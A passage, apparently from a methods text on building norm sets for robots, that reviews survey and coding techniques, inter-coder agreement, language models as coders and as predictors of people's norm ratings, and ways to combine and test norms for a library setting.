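Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, had people write the conditions themselves, whereas the researcher in the library example had to infer most of them. They gave US workers on Mechanical Turk a setting and a behavior, and asked for situations in which the behavior would be "expected", "okay" or "unexpected". Workers described each situation with constraints on the place, people's roles and attributes, and what else people were doing. They chose constraints from menus or wrote their own, and joined them with "and" or "or". For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected if the person is the dentist, or if the person is a patient who is checking in.

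The result covers 129 settings and contains about 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.63 constraints per norm. The paper gives two figures for the number of different constraints, 63,000 and 70,000. Suggestions for the roles and behaviors came from GPT-3, an early language model, but people wrote the situations.

Ziems and colleagues point out that the norm for a combination of conditions may not follow from the norms for each condition alone. A waiter may drink soda, and people may usually drink soda while they work, but a waiter may not drink soda while working. A coder who recorded the first two facts in separate rows could not derive the third. The task also works well for finding exceptions. A visitor who would never list "you may shout if there is a fire" could easily answer "When would it be okay to shout in here?"

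The labels are less suitable for a norm set. "Expected" covers both what duty requires and what people very probably do, and "unexpected" covers both what is forbidden and what is merely improbable. A low appropriateness rating has the same ambiguity. Other people judged 82.5% of a sample of the situations to be sensible, meaning that all the constraints could hold at once, but only about 55% to have the correct label. Ziems and colleagues attribute the disagreements to differences in background. For instance, one worker knew that Cambodians honor their ancestors at New Year, while another marked this custom as unexpected. A library that borrowed these norms would have to check them with its own visitors.

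### Words for deontic force

The force column is still empty. Other visitors can supply the force by completing a sentence such as "In this library, talking above a whisper is ___" with a word from a fixed list. Malle developed such a list in four online studies. The coder should not guess the force from how strict "don't" sounds.

In the first study, 120 people ranked 23 words for either prescriptions or prohibitions from strongest to weakest. Individual rankings correlated with the group's at 0.60 on average for prescriptions and 0.76 for prohibitions. In the second study, nearly 400 people rated a shorter selection from 1 to 10. The average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the average ranks from the first study, and words that appeared in two different lists got almost the same rating in both.

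The third study asked 202 people to imagine joining a new community and learning its norms. They also rated words for permissions from −1 (slightly discouraged) to +1 (slightly encouraged). "Discretionary" was neutral (−0.05), but "permitted" leaned toward encouragement (0.41) and "tolerated" toward discouragement (−0.25). A visitor who says that the staff "tolerate" coffee may therefore mean that it is slightly discouraged.

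In the fourth study, 190 people both ranked and rated eight words. Malle kept the words whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap in either task. Their average ratings, from 1 ("a little bit") to 11 ("extremely"), were:

| Prescription | Rating | Prohibition | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| required | 10.30 | forbidden | 10.58 |
| expected | 8.87 | barred | 9.47 |
| called for | 7.31 | unacceptable | 7.31 |
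| encouraged | 6.31 | objectionable | 5.89 |
| suggested | 5.36 | frowned upon | 4.25 |

The last figure may be a misprint for 4.51, the midpoint of the interval that Malle reports for it (3.94 to 5.08).

The order of the words is better established than the distances between them. Malle leaves open whether the step from "suggested" to "encouraged" is as large as the one from "encouraged" to "called for", although both are about one point. Dividing the ratings by 11 would put "forbidden" at −0.96 on the scale from −1 to +1, but the second decimal means little. Agreement also looks somewhat better than it was, because Malle selected the words after dropping people whose order ran opposite to the group's. In the third study, he dropped 15 of the 101 people who rated prescriptions for this reason. People also judged the words without any particular act in mind, and "unacceptable" may be weaker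 for chewing gum than for shoving.

### Measuring agreement between coders

Coding involves many decisions, so the researcher needs to know whether someone else would have made the same ones. She writes a codebook that defines each column, states conventions such as the one for "be quiet", and gives examples of borderline answers. She and a colleague then code the same 100 answers without conferring.

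Suppose they assign the same operator to 85 of the 100. Some of these matches are due to chance. If she coded 50% of the answers as prohibitions, 30% as prescriptions and 20% as permissions, and her colleague coded 60%, 20% and 20%, the agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.40. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that the coders achieved:

κ = (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) = (0.85 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.40) = 0.75.

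A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. By convention, values above about 0.6 count as substantial.

Malle and colleagues report only that their coders' raw agreement on merging answers was "> .80%", presumably meaning more than 80%. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often the coders would agree by chance. If two coders each call 90% of answers prohibitions and 10% prescriptions, they will agree on 82% by chance, so an observed agreement of 82% gives a kappa of 0. With thirty equally common labels, chance agreement is only about 3%, and an observed agreement of 80% gives a kappa of 0.79. The figure also depends on what the researchers counted. If coders judged whether each pair of answers expressed the same norm, most pairs would obviously be different, and even careless coders would agree on those.

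Watkins and Westphal call their own 80% agreement "a very strong score". They disagreed where one had extracted a statement that the other had missed, and after discussion they accepted all of these statements. One coder working alone would have missed some norms, so a second coder for interviews helps find norms as well as check labels.

The researcher should calculate kappa before the coders discuss their differences. In *From Statute to Control Flow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), legally trained annotators coded provisions from laws and company policies. Their kappa for the type of norm was 0.76 at first and 0.91 after they reconciled their answers. Only the 0.76 measures how well people could apply the instructions independently. The researcher should also calculate kappa for each column, because coders may agree on operators but disagree on conditions.

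### Language models as coders

Coding by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues cite anecdotal reports that an experienced coder can turn only four or five pages of law a day into formal rules. A language model can code that much in minutes. Using a model to code what people have said is also less ambitious than using it to answer in their place.

Strong models now come close to human coders at sorting answers into categories. In one comparison in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the original coders at about 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, while those coders agreed with each other at 0.45. Weaker models did not always do as well. *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (2026) tested a task closer to merging paraphrases, in which GPT-5 and human coders developed their own categories for open survey answers. On an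 index where 1 means identical groupings, agreement was 0.61 between the model and the humans, 0.68 among the humans, and 0.76 among repeated runs of the model. An alpha of 0.45 is low, so a model that matches human coders at that level still codes poorly, and the remedy is probably a clearer codebook.

The way researchers choose test answers affects how closely a model appears to agree with human coders. For *The As-If Machine* (2026), two people and a model coded 200 open answers, and the model's kappa was 0.91 with one person and 0.80 with the other. But the researchers had picked half of the answers using a model's labels, which can inflate agreement. On the 100 answers they drew at random, the model's kappa fell to 0.71 and 0.66, compared with 0.80 between the two people.

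It also matters whether people code blind or review the model's work. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), models split instruction files for programming assistants into single statements, much like splitting compound answers. A reviewer who checked 60 statements accepted where the models had made the cuts for 92% of them and how they had restated the text for 93%. When assigning categories, however, the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67 to 0.80, but with human coders at only 0.46 to 0.52. Agreement between models therefore can't replace a human check. *Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) makes the same point about its three model coders, whose median kappa was 0.88.

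*PolicyKG* (2026) tested how well a small open model identifies the deontic operator, or type of norm, in sentences from institutional policies. The model chose the right type for 86.9% of the sentences, with a kappa of 0.71, which implies that chance would have given about 55%. On a sample of 50 sentences that three people also coded, the model's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.63, compared with 0.84 among the people themselves.

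Exceptions are harder for models to convert. Chen and colleagues found that models often apply a general rule and silently drop its exception, or attach the exception to the wrong rule. Experts checked 200 model drafts and found only 40% structurally correct without edits. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 recovered between 55% and 64% of the exceptions in the provisions that had them. GPT-5.2's score for connecting the parts correctly was 0.22 without exceptions, 0.18 with one, and 0.07 when an exception had its own exception. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The provisions were also more complicated than most library answers, but an answer like "no food except water, and not even that by the computers" contains an exception to an exception, the structure on which GPT-5.2 scored lowest.

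Horner and colleagues used earlier models to turn part of an Australian telecommunications code into defeasible rules. The table lists the errors they describe alongside equivalents for the library.

| Error | In the telecommunications code | In the library |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong operator | The company must close a complaint if the customer consents, instead of may | Cardholders must use the computers |
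| Missing general rule | Four permissions to close a complaint, but no rule against closing it | Visitors may drink water, with no ban on other drinks |
| Invented condition | The company may close a complaint after a step that the text does not mention | Visitors must not talk during exam season |
| "And" for "or" | Several grounds that must all hold, when one is enough | Visitors must not eat and drink at the same time |

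The wrong operator disappeared after the researchers revised their instructions to the model. Invented content may be more persistent in short answers, which often lack context, as *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025) notes. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models coded people's reasons for judging literary style. The models found most of what two human coders had agreed on, but in the more interpretive categories they also flagged things that one or both coders had not. A model given only "be quiet" could easily do the same, so it should also get the question, the respondent's role and the interviewer's notes.

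Negation needs its own test, and Horner and colleagues check its placement in every rule. "You don't have to whisper" means that whispering isn't required, while "you must not whisper" means that it is forbidden. A respondent who writes "no eating" under "What are you not allowed to do here?" means that eating is forbidden, although combining the question and answer literally would forbid not eating. To test how negation is handled, the researcher can mix twenty such answers, whose correct norm statements are already known, with the real ones.

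She can also require the model to quote the words that support each cell, and to leave the cell blank if there are none. This makes it easy to spot a detail the model invented, such as an exam season, but it doesn't catch an exception or sanction attached to the wrong rule, because the quoted words do appear in the answer. In answer 5, a model could quote "or you pay a fine" correctly but attach the fine to the rule about ringing phones. A person should therefore compare every statement that has a condition, an exception or a sanction with the original answer, and can check a random sample of the rest.

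## Using language models to predict or extend respondents' answers

Besides coding answers, a language model can propose candidate norms for people to accept or reject, or it can predict the ratings people would give. Respondents can reject a wrong proposal in a few seconds, but a wrong prediction can enter the norm set without any respondent having seen it.

### How a prediction test works

The researcher gives the model the same behaviors and rating scale as the respondents, and asks it to predict their average rating for each behavior. She measures how far the predictions are from the actual averages, and compares this with how far each respondent's ratings are from those averages. In this invented example, four visitors use a scale from 0 to 9 to rate how appropriate three behaviors are at the reading tables.

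| | Read | Eat | Talk on the phone | Mean distance from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visitor A | 9 | 1 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Visitor B | 7 | 5 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Visitor C | 9 | 2 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Visitor D | 7 | 4 | 1 | 1.00 |
| **Visitors' average** | 8 | 3 | 2 | |
| Model | 7.6 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 0.60 |

For visitor A, the distances are 1, 2 and 0, which average 1. The model's average distance is smaller than that of any of the four visitors, although none of them misunderstands the library. Visitor B is relaxed about sandwiches and visitor C about phones. Such differences largely cancel out in the average, and the model only has to predict the average. A stricter test compares each visitor with the average of the other three, which raises the visitors' distances by a third.

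Even if the model predicts the ratings well, it can't replace the visitors, since the right answer for eating is 3 only because visitors rated it that way. If they began to object less to eating, the right answer would change, and researchers could learn this only by collecting new ratings.

### 555 pairings in the United States

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* compares four models with the 555 people who took the 2023 US survey, which collected ratings of 37 behaviors in 15 situations. In 2025, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues asked each model five times to estimate the average US rating for each of the 555 behavior-situation pairings, then averaged its answers.

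| Model | Mean distance from the human average | People it beat | People it beat when rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column is the fairer comparison because people could answer only in whole numbers. GPT-5's predictions accounted for slightly more of the variation in the human averages than GPT-4.5's (91% against 89%), but they had larger errors in points. A designer who uses a cut-off to separate prohibitions from permissions needs the predicted ratings themselves to be accurate.

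The tasks also differed, because people gave their own ratings while the models predicted an average. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is already an estimate of a shared standard. That is partly true, but people's own opinions can also affect their ratings. The researchers suggest asking people to predict the average too.

Some arithmetic shows how little it takes to beat an individual. The survey's typical standard error of 0.32, with about 40 ratings per pairing, implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 2. If errors are roughly normal, the average of n new respondents would miss the survey's average by about

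0.8 × √(4.1/n + 0.1) points.

Seven new respondents per pairing would miss by 0.66, about as much as GPT-4.5 did. A new sample of 40 would miss by only 0.36.

Another objection is that the survey data may have been in the models' training text, since the ratings date from January 2023, before these models came out. Simple copying is unlikely, because a model that had memorized the results would not have missed some of them by four points. But a model could still have learned from articles about this survey or the 1974 study it extends. Testing the models on behaviors for which nobody has published ratings would rule this out.

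### Errors that models share

The largest errors often went in the same direction. The table gives the average human rating and each model's estimate for four pairings.

| | People | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in class | 7.9 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Read in church | 6.4 | 2.7 | 8.1 | 2.4 | 4.9 |
| Mumble at the movies | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
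| Kiss at the movies | 4.6 | 7.4 | 7.5 | 6.8 | 6.1 |

A classroom assistant that relied on Claude Sonnet 4 would have objected to students reading. Strimling and colleagues suggest that people took "read in church" to mean reading hymns and scripture, while the models treated it as reading a book during the service. The models may have misjudged mumbling in a movie theater because mumbling sounds rude in general, though it is the considerate way to talk there. They may have misjudged kissing at the movies because it is more common in fiction than people would like it to be near them. These explanations are guesses, and a clearer description, such as "read a novel in church", might remove some of the errors.

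Because the errors overlap, asking several models helps less than one might hope. If k equally accurate models have errors that correlate at ρ, averaging their predictions multiplies the typical error by

√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

The correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with an average of 0.49. Averaging four models would therefore reduce the typical error by about a fifth, whereas independent errors would allow averaging to halve it. Even a hundred such models would reduce it by only 30%. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025) found the same pattern on a task unrelated to norms. Groups of models soon stopped improving as they grew, while groups of people kept improving, and mixed groups eventually did best. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is right.

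### Other countries and languages

Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test in 2026 with the survey of 150 pairings in 90 societies. They asked four models for the average rating in a named society, on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5. This time they compared each respondent with the average of the others.

| Model | Mean distance from the human average | Locals it beat, on average | Lowest and highest society | Estimated differences between societies, relative to real ones |
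|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.87 | 55% | 5%, 94% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.93 | 46% | 2%, 92% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 82% | 17%, 99% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.85 | 58% | 4%, 99% | 47% |

Relative to the width of the scale, these errors are about twice as large as those in the US study. Within a society, the models still ordered the pairings well, with average correlations of 0.83 to 0.87. They were much worse at predicting which societies were stricter about a given pairing (correlations of 0.23 to 0.33). They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviors such as talking and reading a newspaper, which matter more in a library.

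The models understated the differences between societies but exaggerated the contrasts within each one. Their ratings were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely as people's and were stricter on average, so a behavior that people find slightly out of place can look forbidden in the models' ratings.

Prompting in the local language helped only modestly. Across 16 societies, it removed between 22% and 69% of the shortfall in the differences between societies, but the added variation did not always match the real differences. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them when prompted in either English or Arabic. When the prompt named no society, three models gave answers closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave answers second closest to its United States estimates, so the researcher should always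 name the community.

Errors were larger in less developed societies, as one would expect if models have less text about them. But most of this gap disappeared once Eriksson and colleagues took into account how unusual a society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied, so lack of text is a plausible but not established cause. Models can also match some groups within a country better than others. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) compared 11 models with 100 people and found that the models' answers were closer to those of younger people with higher incomes. Such answers may therefore be a poor guide to the norms of a public library, which also serves retirees and people without a home.

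The models also estimated change poorly. Eriksson and colleagues asked them to estimate ratings from twenty years earlier and compared the implied changes with the measured ones. Without the items about headphones, the correlation was near zero for three models and 0.35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Rules that a group makes for itself

A country's norms appear in public text, but one clinic's rule that visitors put their cups on the left-hand tray may not appear anywhere. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites the view that the most fundamental barrier to simulating people's answers is that some settings have little coverage in training data.

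*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn such rules on the spot. Its example is a new employee at a care home who has to work out how residents line up for snacks and when anyone may change the television channel. In the test, a model controls a newcomer in a simulated place, such as a café, where an arbitrary hidden norm applies to everyone. Anyone who breaks it gets a red X that everyone can see. After 200 steps, the newcomer has to complete new tasks without breaking the norm.

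Claude Opus 5 did this in 55% of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44%. The models learned mainly from their own violations and hardly at all from watching others comply. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol kept following a mistaken rule against approaching members of another group, although it had seen 173 such approaches go unpunished. When Li and colleagues told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its success rate rose to 91%. The model had failed mostly because it hadn't been told the norm, which the researcher can get from the staff.

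Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026), in *LoSoNA*, found something similar with 38 group chats whose members follow an unstated norm, such as answering bad news with a practical next step rather than sympathy. Eight models followed the norm in 33% of the chats on average, and in 46% when the prompt mentioned that a local norm might apply. With this hint, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84% and Claude Fable 5 reached 82%, but one model got worse. The researchers had made the test hard by dropping chats in which a Gemini model followed the norm without seeing any examples. Newer models may do better on both tests, but a model still has to read or observe a rule to know it.

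Sometimes people don't agree on the answer either. *Where Norms and References Collide* (Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues, 2026) presents scenes in kitchens, restaurants and libraries in which a norm settles what a speaker means. Someone who asks for "the mug" while serving drinks presumably wants the clean one. Even the strongest models were inconsistent, especially when norms were implicit or in conflict. But when 210 people answered the original questions, they chose the expected object alone in only 31% of answers about tidying a library with conflicting norms, so a model's "error" on such a scene may be weak evidence about the model.

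### Models as a source of candidate norms

Inaccuracy matters less when people judge every suggestion. In *NORMCRAFT*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had one model propose norms for questions involving other cultures and gave the proposals to a second, small model, which wrote the answers. Without proposals, 52% of the answers contained at least one norm from a reference list. Proposals from Claude Opus 5.5 raised this to 84%, but on average only 49% of the norms in an answer matched the list. Some of the others may be real norms that the list lacks, but a designer should expect to discard many proposals.

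Models are better at suggesting some kinds of conditions than others. For NORMBANK, Ziems and colleagues had GPT-3 suggest values for workers to choose from. Workers had to write their own in 9% of cases for people's roles, 27% for the environment, 33% for people's attributes and 59% for what else people were doing. GPT-3 is an old model, but the order makes sense, because a clinic has few roles and many things that someone might be doing.

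A model asked to play many respondents and write a free list for each will probably repeat the obvious norms and miss the rare ones, which are the main reason to look for more candidates. Qiu, Brisebois and Sun (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?*, tried this approach with a simpler task, naming words that begin with F. They had models simulate 106 people, giving the age, education and number of answers of each person in the prompts. The people produced 476 different words, including 201 that only one person named. The most varied model produced 226, including 73 that appeared in only one simulated person's answers, and combining models did not close the gap. It is better to ask a model directly for unusual cases, such as "What could a visitor do with a chair that others would mind?"

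Simulated ratings have the same defect. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites an earlier study in which GPT-3.5 answered several nuanced questions nearly the same way every time. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) tested whether simulated people combine answers as real people do. On two US surveys, all six models left out some kinds of real respondents. Under the main settings, they did worse than a program that drew each answer at random from the real distribution. A model may therefore predict an average correctly but miss a split among a library's visitors.

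### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using models to widen the search and to decide what to ask people first. Going through the objects in the library produced 400 possible actions, or 3,200 with three conditions, which is far too many for a survey.

1. A model adds candidates to those from free lists, stories and staff, and she marks their source.
2. Two or three models predict a rating from 1 to 6 for every item. She repeats some requests with the options in reverse order, since *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) cites evidence that order and labels affect models' answers.
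3. Visitors rate every item with a prediction between about 2.5 and 4.5, because an error of one point could change the verdict. They also rate everything that could cause serious harm, whatever the prediction.
4. Staff supply the rules that are peculiar to the building.
5. Visitors rate a random sample of the remaining items as a check.

The check needs new respondents from this library, and she should decide beforehand what result would be good enough. Getting 40 ratings for each of 60 items takes 60 people who rate 40 items apiece. If all 60 predicted verdicts are right, the error rate among the remaining items is probably below 5%. That could still mean more than a hundred wrong verdicts in 2,500 items, so she should label the unrated ones as predictions and have the machine ask before it relies on them.

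*When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), a paper on consumer panels, distinguishes between trusting the model, correcting it and abandoning it. If a model's predictions of library visitors' ratings are consistently too strict or too extreme, the researcher can fit a straight line that converts them into human ratings, then test the corrected predictions on another group of visitors. If the errors follow no pattern, she should drop the predictions. In a clinic, she should check patients and nurses separately, because a model that predicts patients' ratings well may still be wrong about what nurses demand of each other.

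## Combining the results into one norm set and testing it

By this stage the researcher has free lists, ratings, vignettes, interviews and perhaps a model's predictions, all about the same library. A machine needs one table that lists each norm once, with its conditions and the evidence for it.

### Eight norms for the library

| Action | Source | Operator | Who and when | Force | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
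| Talk above a whisper | Free lists | must not | Visitors at the reading tables, except in an emergency | unacceptable | 0.90–0.95 |
| Take a phone call | Free lists, vignettes | must not | Visitors at the reading tables, unless the call is urgent and they whisper | objectionable | 0.75–0.90 |
| Sit next to a stranger | Newcomers | must not | Visitors, when other tables are free | frowned upon | 0.75–0.85 |
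| Return books by the due date | Interviews, written policy | must | Borrowers | required | 0.95–1.00 |
| Use the computers | Interviews | may | Cardholders | none | 0.80–0.95 |
| Set fire to anything | List of possible actions | must not | Everyone, always | forbidden | 1.00 |
| Eat a dry snack | Librarians, written policy | must not | Visitors, anywhere inside | unacceptable (staff) | visitors 0.20–0.35, staff 0.90–1.00 |
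| Tell anyone what a visitor has borrowed | Staff manual | must not | Staff, unless the visitor herself asks | forbidden (staff) | staff 1.00 |

The entries are invented. The rule about borrowing records comes from the staff manual because visitors seldom see any record but their own. It would also bind a robot that works at the desk. Respondents chose the words for each norm's force from Malle's list. For the last column, 40 visitors who had supplied none of the norms said whether regular visitors expect each other to follow each norm or, in the case of the computers, accept it. They could answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". All ten librarians answered the same question about the two staff rules.

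### Support as an interval

Suppose ten visitors are asked about the norm against phone calls. Six affirm it, one denies it and three don't know. The three might all come to agree or all come to disagree, so support lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The lower end is the share who affirm the norm, and the upper end is one minus the share who deny it.

Such intervals come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a mathematical theory of evidence that distinguishes ignorance from disagreement. If five people affirm a norm and five deny it, both ends of the interval are 0.5, but if nobody knows, the interval runs from 0 to 1. *Mental Representations and Computational Modeling of Context-Specific Human Norm Systems* (Sarathy, Scheutz and colleagues, 2017) attaches an interval to every norm. In its library example, the interval is 0.9 to 1 for the duty to be quiet and 0.3 to 0.6 for the ban on talking.

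Simple counting ignores the size of the sample, since 600 yeses, 100 noes and 300 don't-knows also give 0.6 to 0.9. Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm instead starts each norm at 0 to 1 and moves the ends with every answer. In simplified form, with illustrative weights,

new end = 0.9 × old end + 0.1 × answer,

where the answer is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A "don't know" counts as 0 for the lower end and 1 for the upper. One "yes" gives 0.10 to 1.00, another gives 0.19 to 1.00, and a "no" after that gives 0.17 to 0.90. After 30 definite answers, the ends are only 0.04 apart.

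With these weights, the last of 30 answers counts about 21 times as much as the first. This suits a robot that has to keep up with changing norms. In a survey, however, the order of respondents means nothing, so counting is better, as long as the researcher reports the number of respondents next to the interval.

Sarathy and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 people's answers about whether six actions were allowed in a library and six on a jogging path. Four of the actions, including running, appeared in both. The intervals converged on the share of people who had said "yes" in each place. But those shares came from the same 30 people, so the test shows that the algorithm can summarize answers, but not whether it can predict what other visitors would say.

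### Which norms to admit

The number of people who list a norm is a poor test for including it in the norm set, because people accept many norms that they don't list. Sarathy and colleagues report that only 32% of people listed using computers as allowed in the library scene, but other people accepted the seven most common answers, including this one, 99% of the time.

The researcher can therefore take candidates from any source and admit a norm if it meets these conditions:

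- The statement names who is bound, where, and an action that others could observe.
- At least 40 people from the group whose norm it is, none of whom supplied it, have judged it, and the lower end of the interval is at least 0.7. If the group is smaller, she asks everyone.
- No part of the group that the norm would burden rejects it.

The reason for choosing a cut-off of 0.7 is that if 28 of 40 randomly chosen visitors affirm a norm, more than half of all visitors very probably would too. The last condition protects people when average support doesn't show that a norm would harm them. For example, 36 of 40 visitors might support a ban on phones that make any sound, while the other four are blind and use phones that read text aloud through a speaker. The ban would have support of 0.90 but would keep those four people from using the library.

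The researcher makes an exception for norms against serious harm, admitting them on the basis of staff reports or a safety manual and confirming them later, because leaving one out is worse than wrongly including one. The researcher keeps a candidate norm that fails the test on file as "unknown" rather than recording it as a permission.

### When staff and visitors disagree

The librarians say food is not allowed, but most visitors accept a dry snack. The researcher should first check that both groups have the same situation in mind. Visitors may have pictured a hot meal when they gave eating in general a very low rating, and the librarians may have been thinking of the shelves rather than the lobby. The two groups do disagree if the librarians still object to a cracker in the lobby because crumbs attract mice.

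Averaging the two groups would put support for the ban at about 0.55 to 0.68, which describes neither group. Weighting the sources has the same drawback. Sarathy and colleagues, whose method allows such weights, describe a newcomer who sees somebody eating under a sign that forbids food. A high weight for the sign would obscure what visitors accept, and a low one would obscure what the library requires. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) define a norm as one agent's evaluation of a behavior in a context. A record that names who holds each norm can contain both the visitors' norm and the library's without contradiction.

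The machine still has to act. A workable order of priority is:

1. Laws and rules that protect people from serious harm come before everything else.
2. Staff decide about the building, the books and their own work, because they are responsible for them.
3. Visitors' norms decide how visitors treat each other, for example where to sit.

The snack ban falls under the staff's authority, so a robot should tell a visitor who asks that the library forbids food. Whether a robot should also enforce a norm on others, for example by scolding someone who is eating, is a separate decision, which the library should make after considering both sets of figures.

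### The starting norm base

In their 2020 paper, Malle and colleagues call the norms that a robot has before it learns anything the starting norm base. They picture it as a cube whose three sides are contexts, actions and deontic force. Each filled cell is a norm,

N = C ↦ D_f(A),

which assigns a force to an action in a context. The norm set for one context is a slice of the cube. A robot that recognizes that it is at the reading tables activates that slice and leaves the others alone.

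With 12 contexts, 200 possible actions and 25 norms per context, only 300 of the 2,400 pairings of context and action have a norm. Malle and colleagues treat an action with no norm in a context as irrelevant to that context, modeling this on people, who think of only a limited set of norms when they see a scene.

For prohibitions, this reasoning does not apply well to machines, which may consider acts that no visitor would, such as burning the newspapers. The robot's planning gives unmapped actions no penalty, so it would be safer for the robot to ask before taking any that could affect someone.

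To choose between actions, the robot adds up the force of the norms that each would violate, ignoring signs, and takes the way to its goal with the lowest total. Efficiency counts as one more norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3. If a robot carrying a book can save a minute by squeezing between two readers, and disturbing readers has a force of −0.6, the detour totals 0.3 and the shortcut 0.6, so it takes the detour. Obeying a norm brings no reward, because otherwise the robot could accumulate endless rewards just by not crashing into things.

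Malle and colleagues also suggest that the robot consult a supervisor before any trade-off in which the force is below a threshold such as 0.5. On their scale from −1 to +1, every prohibition is below 0.5, so the robot would have to ask about even trivial prohibitions. Requiring consultation when the absolute value of the force is above 0.5 would reserve the supervisor's time for important norms.

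### Testing with new people and new cases

Forty visitors who have had no part in the work can read short descriptions of incidents and say whether others in the library would mind. The researcher then compares their answers with what the norm set forbids. Suppose most of the visitors say others would mind 24 of 60 incidents, and the norm set forbids 20 of these and 3 of the other 36. It matches the visitors' answers on 53 incidents, or 88%, but a norm set that forbade nothing would match on 36, or 60%. The four incidents it wrongly allows deserve more attention than the percentage, because one of them might concern a child's safety.

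Some incidents should take place in variants of the setting that nobody has described, such as story hour, exam week or another branch. Ayub and Wagner (2020) encountered such variation in *What am I allowed to do here?*, when they took Pepper, a humanoid robot, to ten places at Pennsylvania State University, including two libraries. Pepper asked up to three questions in each place about what it was permitted to do, and an experimenter typed the answers. Quiet talking was permitted in one library but not in the other, and Pepper stored an interval of 0 to 0.5 for libraries in general. It thus recorded a difference between the two libraries as ignorance about libraries, although nobody had been unsure. If a norm fails in a new variant, the researcher should add a condition or split the setting instead of lowering the norm's support.

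To look for missing prohibitions, she can give testers the finished norm set and ask, "What is the worst thing a machine could do here without breaking any of these?" A tester might answer that it could block the fire exit, photograph children or follow someone around the shelves. Librarians, parents and teenagers will probably give different answers.

A machine that runs on a language model needs a further check, because its training alone may lead it to whisper in a library, whether or not it uses the norm set. Li and colleagues made up 50 arbitrary norms for the NormGym benchmark so that an agent could not succeed by recalling familiar ones. The researcher can similarly add a harmless invented rule, such as leaving every chair facing the window, to a test copy of the norm set and see whether the machine follows it.

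### The norm-learning game

Malle and colleagues propose that people from the community then correct the robot in a game, in text or virtual reality, where mistakes harm nobody. A teacher tells the robot where it is and gives it a task, the robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher comments on them. In a library, the task might be to bring a book to a reader. The robot could make three kinds of mistake:

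- **Wrong context.** It plans to announce the title aloud, as it would at the desk. The teacher replies that it is at the reading tables by then.
- **Missing norm.** It plans to put the book down at once. The teacher adds that it also has to wait until the reader looks up.
- **Wrong force.** It hurries and makes noise. The teacher explains that being quiet matters more than being quick.

The game works well for teaching prohibitions because the robot can propose forbidden acts that a learner would rarely see anyone commit. It can also compare corrections from many teachers and point out contradictions. The proposed first version limits teachers to a fixed set of actions and types of feedback to keep things simple.

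In 2020 this was a design, and Malle and colleagues wrote that a full test was "yet to come". Researchers have since built parts of it. In *Learning Reward Functions from a Combination of Demonstration and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), Hsiung, Rosen and colleagues had a simulated robot learn to reach a goal while avoiding forbidden rooms. The robot moved on a grid of 50 colored squares, and programs rather than people taught it. Instruction kept violations low and evaluation helped the robot reach the goal, so a mix of 70% instruction and 30% evaluation was the best compromise. In *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022), a simulated robot learned faster when teachers could say which rooms were acceptable instead of correcting single steps.

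In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching*, participants taught a simulated robot to behave properly in a healthcare setting, and 89.5% of them both gave instructions and evaluated its proposals. Chi and Malle (2023), in *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, add that whether people instruct or evaluate depends on the robot's progress and on how much they have come to trust it. The game should therefore accept both instructions and evaluations.

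None of these projects gave a robot norms from a survey, had the surveyed community correct it, and then tested it among those people. Ayub and Wagner used a real robot, but they left acting on the learned norms to future work. Hsiung and colleagues also note that people disagree about norms, a difficulty that doesn't arise with simulated teachers. Until somebody runs the full test, a library should treat the game as a sensible way to find errors, not as proof that a robot is ready.

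### Objections to machines that follow norms

A norm set can pass every test and still guide behavior badly. In 2023, the philosophers Coggins and Steinert described seven problems with robots that follow norms, and several apply directly to norms from surveys.

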